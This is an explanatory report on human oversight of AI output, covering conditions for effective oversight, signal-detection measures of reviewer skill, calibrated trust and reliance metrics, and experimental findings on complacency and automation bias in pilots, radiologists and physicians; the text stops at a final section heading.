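# Human Oversight of AI Output: Reviewer Skills, Breadth of Expertise and Calibrated Trust

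## What does overseeing an AI system involve?

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system's work and intervene where needed to reduce risk. Examples include a radiologist who corrects a scan report drafted by software and a remote operator who can halt a driverless vehicle. Psychologists and engineers have spent decades studying how people supervise automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, but the work to be supervised is now more varied. The same AI system can draft a contract or write software, and the person who must judge the result may know little about either.

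The definition is slightly shortened from *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar for researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer scientists. The report describes the aim of oversight as "sufficiently mitigating risks", so somebody has to decide how much remaining risk is tolerable. The seminar's legal working group noted that legal criteria alone cannot settle that. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the same seminar, adds that oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns people to it and trains them. Someone who skims a chatbot's summary before forwarding it is a reviewer (the person who accepts, corrects or rejects an output) but hardly an overseer in that full sense, although both have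 to notice when something is wrong.

Researchers disagree about what oversight includes. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat performance monitoring and engineering decisions as separate from oversight, though an overseer may also have those duties. Gaube and colleagues include them. Their framework has a real-time layer, where a radiologist corrects one patient's report, and a systemic layer, where a developer notices that a model is losing accuracy over many cases and retrains it. A compliance layer covers people such as a hospital officer who can order that retraining. The wider view has some merit because some failures don't show up in any single output. For example, each of a hiring tool's recommendations can look defensible even when a year of recommendations, taken together, shows discrimination.

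### Reviewing, monitoring and directing

"Overseeing AI" covers at least three jobs: reviewing a finished output, monitoring a running system, and directing an agent.

In a review, the output doesn't change while the reviewer checks it. The reviewer can reread a diagnosis or a ranked list of applicants, look up a source or redo a step, within whatever time the employer allows. Lawyers and engineers call this arrangement a "human in the loop" because a person has to approve the output before it takes effect.

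A person who monitors a system as it acts, and may step in, is instead "on the loop". One of the Dagstuhl working groups sketched how this might work for driverless cars. A remote overseer is responsible for a fleet within some area but does not watch it continuously. The vehicles make split-second decisions themselves but escalate critical situations, interrupting whatever else the overseer is doing. The overseer first has to work out from a distance what is going on, and can then choose a route, call in a task force or put the vehicle into a safe state. Attention and speed usually matter more here than they do for someone checking a document.

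An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The person directing it sets the goal, decides what the agent may access, and judges the results. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) similarly describes people's contribution to AI-assisted work as specifying objectives, planning, selecting and combining outputs, and evaluating them critically. Much of this happens before there is any output to check, so granting permissions carelessly can undo the benefit of a careful review later. Gaube and colleagues doubt that real-time oversight is feasible for some systems of interacting agents, which may need guardrails that developers build in before deployment.

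The jobs run into each other, of course. Someone who directs a coding agent all morning ends up reviewing code. But the general drift seems to be away from doing and towards checking. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, which *Who Thinks First?* (2026) summarises, knowledge workers described a shift from gathering information to verifying it, and from executing tasks to overseeing them. (These are workers' own descriptions. Nobody timed them.)

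### Four conditions for effective oversight

Having a person oversee an AI system does not by itself reduce any risk. The Dagstuhl participants adopted four conditions that Sterz and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. They consider an overseer effective if and only if all four hold.

- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it. A physician with long experience of a disease will see that a diagnosis is wrong where a newcomer lets it pass.
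- Causal power: the overseer can do something that really changes the outcome. A stop button gives this power only if it is connected to the machine.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose an action and follow through with it. If watching a fleet of vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the condition fails.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions, and overrides the system whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly, meets the other conditions and makes things worse.

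Philosophers commonly require something like the first three for moral responsibility, which is why Sterz and colleagues sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A person who could not have seen the error, or could not have stopped it, was therefore not responsible for it in this sense, even if their job description says otherwise. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes shift the blame onto such people anyway.

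Sterz and colleagues intentionally leave competence off the list of conditions because they see it as something that makes a person more likely to meet them. When they map individual factors onto the conditions, subject knowledge supports epistemic access and sometimes causal power, but not self-control or fitting intentions. Specialists can still be exhausted after a double shift, for example. Epistemic access can also come from explanations of how the system reached its output, log files, clearer displays, and tools that flag the cases most in need of review. How much epistemic access these can give a person without subject knowledge is an empirical question.

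### Specialists, generalists and knowledge distance

In this report, a specialist is a person with deep knowledge of the field under review, while a generalist has working knowledge of many fields and deep knowledge of few. These labels depend on the task, so a tax lawyer is a specialist when reviewing a tax opinion and a layperson when reviewing a treatment plan.

Outsiders also differ in knowledge distance, which is how far their own field lies from the field of the task. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) used the idea in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, an experiment at a large UK firm that tested whether generative AI lets people from one occupation do the work of another equally fast and well. According to an account in Fortune (2026), participants wrote articles, which was normally the job of the firm's web analysts. With AI help, marketing specialists, whose field is adjacent,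 matched the analysts' quality, but technology specialists with the same tools consistently fell short. Because the participants were writing articles rather than reviewing them, distance may not hurt a reviewer in the same way or to the same degree.

The question is pressing because AI lets people produce work they could not have done themselves. Until recently, anyone who could write a passable legal draft or a working program could usually judge one too. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, describe practitioners who must now supervise work they cannot do but are still answerable for. In one example, one author's eight-year-old daughter used ChatGPT for lyrics and the music generator Suno for the rest, and had a song on Spotify within hours. She could tell whether the lyrics expressed what she wanted, but she had not acquired a composer's expertise. That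 hardly matters for a song, but a similar lack of expertise would matter for a drug dosage.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, surveyed 1,106 employed adults for *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) and found that 20% now use AI for at least one task that used to go to a coworker or contractor. In another Epoch AI survey, 21% of those who use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks had started doing new tasks because of it. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) reports that workers use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, and that some of these tasks become a regular part of how they use it. These figures don't measure how many of the tasks were beyond the worker's own ability, since people also hand work to colleagues to save time. But when AI takes over a task from a specialist coworker, the person who would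 have vouched for the work is no longer involved.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The four conditions help identify what an overseer lacks. They do not measure how well a given reviewer performs, because they are deliberately vague about quantities ("sufficient" knowledge, "fitting" intentions). To measure this, researchers use signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for decisions based on noisy evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers by treating an error in the output as the signal.

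A reviewer either flags an output as wrong or accepts it. Flagging a wrong output is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Flagging a right output is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct acceptance. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs flagged. These measures require somebody to establish which outputs were wrong. That is easy for arithmetic but hard for fairness, where, as the same three researchers point out, one has to choose a standard before one can define an error.

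Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 5% are wrong, and catches 44% of the errors but also wrongly flags 10% of the correct outputs. The reviewer flags 117 outputs in total, made up of 22 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Of the 883 outputs the reviewer accepts, 28 are wrong. The error rate among accepted outputs is therefore about 3.2%, down from 5%, which is a smaller improvement than most people would expect from human review.

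The reviewer also made the right call on 877 of the 1,000 outputs, or 87.7%. Someone who accepted everything unread would have scored 95%. Raw accuracy is close to useless here because it mixes up two different things: how well the reviewer tells right from wrong, and how strict or lenient the reviewer is. A strict reviewer flags on slight suspicion and a lenient one lets doubtful work through, and either may have a good or a poor eye for errors. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of formulas,

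$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $H$ is the catch rate, $F$ the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal curve. The sensitivity $d'$ is zero for a reviewer who flags right and wrong outputs equally often, and it grows as the reviewer tells them apart better. The criterion $c$ is positive for a lenient reviewer and negative for a strict one. For the reviewer above, $d'$ is 1.13 and $c$ is 0.72: some ability to spot errors, and a marked reluctance to flag.

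The figures below compare that reviewer with three others, all checking the same 1,000 outputs. They assume the simplest version of the theory, in which the strength of the evidence varies by the same amount for right and wrong outputs.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Outputs flagged | Real errors among them | Errors accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above ($d'$ = 1.13) | 44% | 10% | 117 | 22 | 28 |
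| Stricter, same $d'$ | 73% | 30% | 321 | 36 | 14 |
| More lenient, same $d'$ | 18% | 2% | 28 | 9 | 41 |
| Better eye ($d'$ = 2) | 76% | 10% | 133 | 38 | 12 |

Telling the reviewer to "be more careful" may produce nothing more than the stricter row, with half the misses and three times as many false alarms. Only the last row reflects greater skill. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, therefore use signal detection theory to model checking tasks in job tests where candidates may use AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the complaint that evaluations of AI tools usually report accuracy and how often people agree with the system, which can hide a shift in how much evidence people demand. (A warning for anyone comparing studies: some researchers treat correct AI advice as the signal, as in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), and a negative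 $c$ then marks a person who leans towards accepting.)

How strict a reviewer should be depends on how common errors are. Suppose the system improves until errors are ten times rarer, while the reviewer's rates of catching errors and raising false alarms stay the same. Among 1,000 outputs there are now 5 errors, and the reviewer catches about 2 and misses about 3. The number of false alarms barely changes, at about 100. Roughly one flag in five used to mark a real error, but now only one in 46 does. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong falls to about 0.3%, but nearly all of that improvement comes from the better system. The reviewer spends as much time as before while catching a tenth as many errors.

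Whether this reviewer should now flag less often depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A flag is worth raising when the expected harm of letting the output through exceeds the expected harm of a needless check. With 5% of outputs wrong, the reviewer's threshold is best if a miss is about eight and a half times as bad as a false alarm. With 0.5% wrong, the same threshold makes sense only if a miss is nearly ninety times as bad. That ratio would be absurdly high for typos in a newsletter, but quite possibly too low for a missed haemorrhage on a head scan.

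## What is calibrated trust, and how is it measured?

Reviewers rarely know exactly how often a system is wrong. They rely on an expectation formed from experience, the system's reputation and what colleagues or the vendor have told them. Psychologists call this expectation "trust", and it is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The idea comes from research on industrial operators, who often had to decide from minute to minute whether to leave a process to an automatic controller or run it by hand.

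### From control rooms to a theory of trust

In 1987 the psychologist Bonnie Muir argued that people can set their trust in a machine at the right level and that designers can help them do it. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) summarises the advice that designers should make the machine's trustworthiness easier to perceive, let users adjust their criteria for trusting it, help them decide which functions to hand over, and correct trust that is set at the wrong level.

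John Lee and Neville Moray then studied people running a simulated process plant. In 1992 they described why operators trust automation, and in 1994 they added the operators' confidence in their own skill. Operators tended to use the automatic controls when they trusted the controls more than themselves, and to take over when they trusted themselves more. Two people with the same trust in a system can therefore make opposite choices. A reviewer working outside their field may rely on a system they trust little because they trust their own judgement even less.

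In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the two ways trust in automation can be poorly calibrated. Misuse means relying on automation when that isn't warranted, and disuse means rejecting automation that would have helped. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

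Misuse and disuse are behaviours, and trust is only one of their causes. By 2004, researchers had variously defined trust as an expectation, an intention to act and a state of vulnerability. Lee and See separated these ideas using a model from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in an uncertain situation where the person is vulnerable, and reliance as the behaviour it can lead to.

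A lawyer uses an AI system to summarise contracts. After checking forty summaries, she believes that it rarely leaves out an important clause. This belief leads her to trust the system, so she intends to forward the next summary without reading the contract. She may still have to read it if her firm insists on a full reading. A colleague who distrusts the system may forward the summary without reading the contract because the client is waiting.

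Trust rests on beliefs about what Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they had the present use in mind. The lawyer's forty summaries are evidence about performance. She would learn about process by finding out that the system reads the whole document and not just the opening pages, and about purpose by finding out that its developers built it for commercial leases. People also infer one from another, for instance by guessing how a system works from its record. According to the research Lee and See review, trust can be fragile when it rests on only one of these and is steadier when it rests on several.

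### Calibration and resolution

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If a system is excellent at one task and poor at another, but a person trusts it only slightly more on the first, resolution is low.

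The specificity of trust describes what the trust attaches to. A person whose trust has high functional specificity might rely on a system's summaries but not on its arithmetic. When trust has high temporal specificity, it changes with the system or the situation, so the person becomes warier after a software update or when a scanned page is blurred.

Calibration alone is not enough, as the following example shows. Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to judge whether a policy covers a claim. Half the claims concern cars and half concern floods. The AI is right on 95% of the car claims and 65% of the flood claims, while the reviewer, working alone, is right on 75% of each kind.

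A reviewer who expects the AI to be right 80% of the time on every claim is perfectly calibrated on average. But this trust has no resolution, so it is too low for car claims and too high for flood claims. Given that belief, a reviewer who is right 75% of the time alone should follow the AI on everything, which gives 80% right answers. A reviewer who knows where the AI is weak follows it on car claims and decides flood claims alone. That gives 85% right answers, the average of 95% on car claims and 75% on flood claims, and cuts errors by a quarter.

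To achieve this, the first reviewer has to trust the AI more on some claims and less on others. Raising or lowering their trust equally on every claim would not work. If it fell to 70% on every claim, they would ignore the AI altogether and score 75%.

Resolution helps only where it changes a decision. If the AI were right on 78% of flood claims, following it everywhere would still be best, so a reviewer would gain nothing by telling its strong area from its weak one. Resolution also requires the AI's errors to follow a pattern. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which they cannot. If all of a system's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow either the AI or the reviewer, whichever is right more often.

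### Measuring appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. Most experiments on AI advice instead measure reliance, specifically whether people follow the AI when they should. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 such experiments and found little agreement on how to measure this. Sixteen of them reported how often the final decisions were right, which does not show how people used the advice.

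To compare the main alternatives, assume that the insurance example has 800 claims, 400 of each kind, and that within each kind the reviewer and the AI err independently. They then disagree on 280 claims, with the AI right on 160 and the reviewer right on 120. The table shows how four reviewers would score if they had the same knowledge of insurance but used the AI differently.

| How the reviewer uses the AI | Final answers right | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
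| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores it | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 100% | 10 points | 0 |
| Always follows it | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 5 points | 0 |
| Follows it on car claims only | 85% | 90% | 34% | 59% | 88% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it in 39% of disagreements, at random | 77% | 85% | 54% | 39% | 61% | 0 | 8 points |

**Acceptance when the AI is right or wrong.** The simplest approach is to count how often people's final answers match the AI's when it is right, and how often when it is wrong. Subtracting these two rates from 100% gives the false-alarm and catch rates of signal detection theory, so a reviewer who accepts 34% of wrong outputs catches 66% of them. The rates are a fair measure of how many errors get through, but they don't show how the person responds to advice. In the first row, a reviewer who never looks at the AI's answers still "accepts" 75% of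 the right ones and only 25% of the wrong ones, because their own answers are usually right.

**Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.** Schemmer and colleagues get around this by having people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. They count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{wrong first answers met by right advice}}$$

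$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{right first answers met by wrong advice}}$$

RAIR is relative AI reliance and RSR is relative self-reliance. The reviewer who ignores the AI now scores 0% on RAIR and 100% on RSR, which is a much better description. The two ratios can also be used to check whether a reviewer does better than the AI alone, which happens when the errors they prevent outnumber the correct answers they reject. In the example, RSR × 120 has to exceed (1 − RAIR) × 160. For the reviewer who follows the AI only on car claims, the figures are 105 and 65.

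The ratios depend on hindsight, though. On car claims, the best reviewer follows the AI even in the 15 cases where the reviewer's own answer is right and the AI's is wrong. These cases lower the self-reliance score, although following the AI was the sound choice given what the reviewer could know. The best possible scores here are 59% and 88%, and reaching 100% on both would require information the reviewer didn't have. The ratios also leave out the 40 claims on which both the reviewer and the AI are wrong. These claims are important for oversight because no disagreement alerts the reviewer to the error.

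The procedure may also change behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have committed to an answer may stick to it, and that thinking first may make them less likely to over-rely on the AI. In much real reviewing, the reviewer has no first answer; for example, someone who checks a contract drafted by an AI has not usually drafted their own version.

**Reliance loss and discrimination loss.** Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start from what an ideal reviewer could achieve with the same information. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. They then split the distance between the person and the ideal into two parts:

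$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

Here $R$ is the ideal reviewer's score and $B$ is the person's actual score. $R^m$ is the best score that anyone could reach while following the AI exactly as often as this person does. $\Delta$ is the most that combining human and AI can gain over the better of the two alone. In the insurance example $R$ is 85% and the AI alone scores 80%, so $\Delta$ is 5 percentage points. (The table leaves out the division by $\Delta$ and gives the losses in points.)

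The ideal reviewer follows the AI in 39% of disagreements, which are all the ones about cars. A reviewer who always follows the AI loses 5 points, all of it reliance loss, because they follow it too often. The reviewer in the last row follows the AI as often as the ideal reviewer but picks the cases at random. They lose 8 points, more than if they had always followed the AI. All of this is discrimination loss, because they rely on the AI the right amount but cannot tell when it is the better guide.

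This distinction changed the interpretation of at least one well-known experiment. Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people questions from the American law school admission test together with AI advice and, in some conditions, explanations. The explanations did not improve results, and the researchers suspected that the explanations had led people to rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants had followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so warning everyone to trust it less would have barely improved results.

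When hardly any two cases are alike, the ideal reviewer that Guo and colleagues simulate from the data can in effect look up each answer, which exaggerates the discrimination loss. They report that their conclusions held with a coarser estimate that avoids this problem. They also acknowledge other limits of their framework. It covers only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, whereas someone reviewing a draft can rewrite part of it. It also doesn't separate people who misjudge the AI from people who misjudge themselves.

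Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have developed measures of this kind mostly on classification tasks, while generative AI tasks often have no single right answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices, many of them crowd workers, and most looked at single interactions, so trust had no chance to develop over weeks of use.

### What a single score can hide

Several experiments show that a rise in "appropriate reliance" can easily mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%). The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. When an AI is right more often than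 it is wrong, anything that makes people follow it slightly more will raise the overall share of appropriate decisions.

The trade-off can also be larger. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched to right advice more often when explanations included examples than when they only pointed to features of the case. But people who saw examples were worse at keeping a right answer against wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. The estimates are imprecise (the fall in self-reliance could be anywhere from 1% to 25%), but reporting only one of the two ratios would have made the examples look like either a clear success or a clear failure.

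Both ratios can still be misinterpreted. Schemmer and colleagues had about 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the AI gave no explanations, participants kept a right answer against wrong advice 72% of the time and a wrong answer against right advice 70% of the time (a relative AI reliance of 30%). They therefore switched at nearly the same rate whether the AI was right or wrong. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could often recognise wrong advice, but the simplest explanation is that they mostly stuck with their first answer.

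When the words that most influenced the AI were highlighted, participants switched in 39% of the cases where they should have and 31% of those where they shouldn't. This suggests some ability to tell the two apart, although the improvement in AI reliance was only just statistically significant. The task was also unusually hard. People did little better than chance on their own, and the researchers had selected the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half.

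### Stated trust and actual reliance

Questionnaires that ask people how much they trust a system are far cheaper than such experiments and remain common. How well do the answers predict what people do?

People's reported willingness to rely on an AI seems to be moderately related to how often they follow it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more willingness to rely on the AI followed its recommendations more often (a correlation of 0.425). That is respectable for a questionnaire, but it accounts for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. Reported willingness was more weakly correlated with using the AI's explanations (0.26), and people who used the underlying evidence more reported less reliance on the AI.

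Reliance can also change with little change in trust. The highlighted words in the hotel experiment raised relative AI reliance by about nine percentage points, but average trust barely changed, from 4.45 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale. Trust had two small effects of its own. More trusting participants accepted more right advice, but they also gave up more right answers in favour of wrong advice. In signal detection terms, trust seems to have lowered participants' threshold for accepting advice without affecting their ability to spot errors.

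Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire on complacency, the tendency to check less on a system that has usually worked. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on complacency caught more of its failures (53.4%) than people who scored low (18.7%), the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See wonder whether people who trust readily are also better at adjusting their trust. They say this needs more research, and a single result is too little to rely on.

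A more basic difficulty with trust scores is that calibrated trust is a relation between a person and a system, and a questionnaire covers only the person. Beltrão and colleagues wanted to give meaning to scores on the Human-Computer Trust Scale, which has nine statements for people to agree or disagree with. They surveyed 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 about face-recognition payments, and also asked them to choose one of seven phrases, such as "I mostly trust it". The scores did not reliably separate neighbouring phrases, so the researchers merged the seven into four groups.

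Beltrão and colleagues argue that people should generally aim for moderate to high trust, and that complete trust may be a warning sign. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, and it improves on treating more trust as always better. But the respondents had only watched a short video about each technology. Whether "I mostly trust it" was too much or too little depends on how well the technology works, which the scale doesn't measure. Beltrão and colleagues themselves insist that a score needs to be interpreted in context. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, who surveyed research on trust calibration in 2023, concluded that the way researchers measure calibration often limits what they can say about the effects of their interventions.

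### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Some researchers now question calibrated trust as a goal, as well as how it is measured. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption that people who trust appropriately will rely appropriately. They interviewed eight graduate students in computer science about explanations of electrical engineering from humans and AI. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent, whereas they used AI constantly despite distrusting it. One knew it made mistakes but admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should." If convenience and privacy drive the use of AI, making students' trust more accurate may not change their behavior.

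Eight interviews cannot establish how common this is, and the students only described their habits; nobody counted how often they accepted a wrong answer. Reliance also means something different here than in the insurance example, because deciding to turn to an AI at two in the morning is separate from deciding to believe its answer. The student who used it too much also spoke of checking it privately. Still, the interviews fit Lee and See's chain well enough. Lee and See wrote that trust guides reliance without completely determining it, so evidence that other things also matter is a weak objection to their theory, though a better one to trying to fix reliance through trust alone.

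Benk and Sokol (2026) make a more radical criticism in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was right about the distance and the hiker was right to believe it, but that is little help in judging whether taking the path was a good decision.

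Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration suits "small-world" problems, where people know the possible states, options and consequences, but suits "large-world" problems badly, because people may not know these things or may have no way to find them out. Calibrating trust requires a way to establish which outputs are correct. It also requires a stable standard, but consulting an AI about a decision can change what people want from the decision. Finally, it requires taking the options and objectives as given, although working them out is often the hard part. Benk and Sokol would rather have researchers study how people and AI systems can choose a decision strategy together and settle what the relevant goals are.

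Benk and Sokol reject the reply that trust calibration only needs a better formal basis, such as the one Guo and colleagues provide. They argue that this framework works because someone has already settled what counts as a good outcome. That seems correct, but much reviewing does involve questions where this is settled, such as whether a cited court case exists or whether a dose is within the safe range. Benk and Sokol don't deny this. They object to trust calibration as a general-purpose approach, and they concede that judging decisions by the quality of the process has its own problems, since most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. Their alternative is also still a sketch, with no measure that an experimenter could use.

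A defender of Lee and See could also say that the hiker's trust was not specific enough. A tool that measures distance well deserves trust about distance, but nothing in its record or purpose justified relying on it for safety in a storm. This is a good answer, but it assumes that the hiker thought to ask about shelter, and people who are new to a field often don't think to ask such questions.

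## Why do people miss errors in systems that are usually right?

People miss errors even when the correct information is on the screen and they know the system sometimes fails. Researchers describe this as complacency, which means checking a system less because it has usually worked, or automation bias, which means following an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. Experiments suggest that both come mostly from ordinary features of attention and judgement, which conscientious people share, rather than from faults of character.

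In *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of experiments, Linda Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. In an omission error, the automated aid fails to detect a problem and the person doesn't notice it either. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction or warning from the aid, either without checking other information or despite information that contradicts it. A lawyer makes an omission error if she reads an AI summary of a contract that leaves out a penalty clause and so never learns that the clause exists. She makes a commission error if the summary gives the wrong notice period and she passes it on to her client without checking the contract. Omission errors are harder for a reviewer to catch, since a missing clause leaves nothing in the summary to raise suspicion.

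### Attention moves to other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

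After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied, so they could evidently see the failures. They missed them when they also had to manage steering and fuel, and the automation's steady behaviour gave them no reason to check it again. The constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor, so steadiness seems to matter as well as quality.

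An office worker who approves AI-drafted letters between phone calls is in much the same position as the people who had to steer. Setting aside an hour only for review would remove the competing tasks, but a whole day of review would create a different problem.

### Long watches and rare errors

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved in small steps around a blank dial and to report the occasional double step. Within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of them. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and they have since found it in people who monitor industrial processes and semi-automated trains, or who watch computer networks for intrusions. Unlike complacency, it doesn't require a second task, because monotony and time are enough to cause it.

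People also miss a larger share of errors simply because errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later experiments suggested that people's ability to distinguish targets had barely changed, but that they wanted stronger evidence before reporting one (a more conservative criterion, in signal detection terms), much as a lenient reviewer flags an output only when the error is obvious.

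A reviewer who catches 44% of errors when one output in 20 is wrong will probably catch a smaller share when one in 200 is wrong, even if they try equally hard. If a review process is planned around the first catch rate, reviewers will therefore probably miss a larger share of errors than planned once the system improves. The better system is usually still worth having, because the errors it avoids outnumber the extra ones that reviewers miss.

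### The aid's answer replaces the search

Automation bias, unlike tiredness or distraction, arises when an aid supplies an answer and the person stops looking for one. In *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew simulated flights in which they could make omission and commission errors. The researchers' attempt to make some pilots feel more accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. When explaining their decisions afterwards, some pilots "remembered" warning signs that would have justified those decisions but had never appeared.

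Skitka then asked whether people with an aid are less watchful than people without one, or whether everybody misses such things. Eighty students worked through eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button when they passed marked points on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to mention six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

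| | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct on the 88 events where the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct on the 12 events where it failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| Correct on all 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Of the six events the aid did not flag, students who had the aid missed 2.44 on average, and students who had never had one missed 0.18. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

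Excessive trust doesn't explain this well. The aid was right 94% of the time on both counts, but the students who used it estimated about 82%. They underestimated its accuracy and still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew were accurate. Distraction doesn't fully explain it either. If the aid had let students shift their attention to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, and it didn't. They may have waited for the next message instead of scanning the gauges.

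A commission error can happen in at least three ways. The person may check only part of the other information, or none of it. They may see the contradiction and decide that the aid is more likely to be right. Or they may look at the contradicting gauge without taking in what it shows. These causes need different remedies, since telling a reviewer to consult the source document won't help if they already consult it and see what the summary led them to expect.

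### Experts are affected too

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that both complacency and automation bias appear in experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency. In the studies reviewed, neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, and working in a team did not remove it.

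The same review proposed that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people allocate attention, and that both depend on the person, the situation and the automation together. This explains why complacency occurs mainly when people have several tasks. It also helps explain the resistance to instructions, because a person can intend to check everything and still attend to whatever is more pressing.

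Medical studies have since produced similar results with AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The drop was considerably smaller for the very experienced readers, but it was still nearly 37 percentage points. Physicians trained in AI were also affected. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, erroneous advice lowered their diagnostic performance by about 14 percentage points compared with error-free advice, even though using the language model was voluntary.

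### More complete automation makes failures worse

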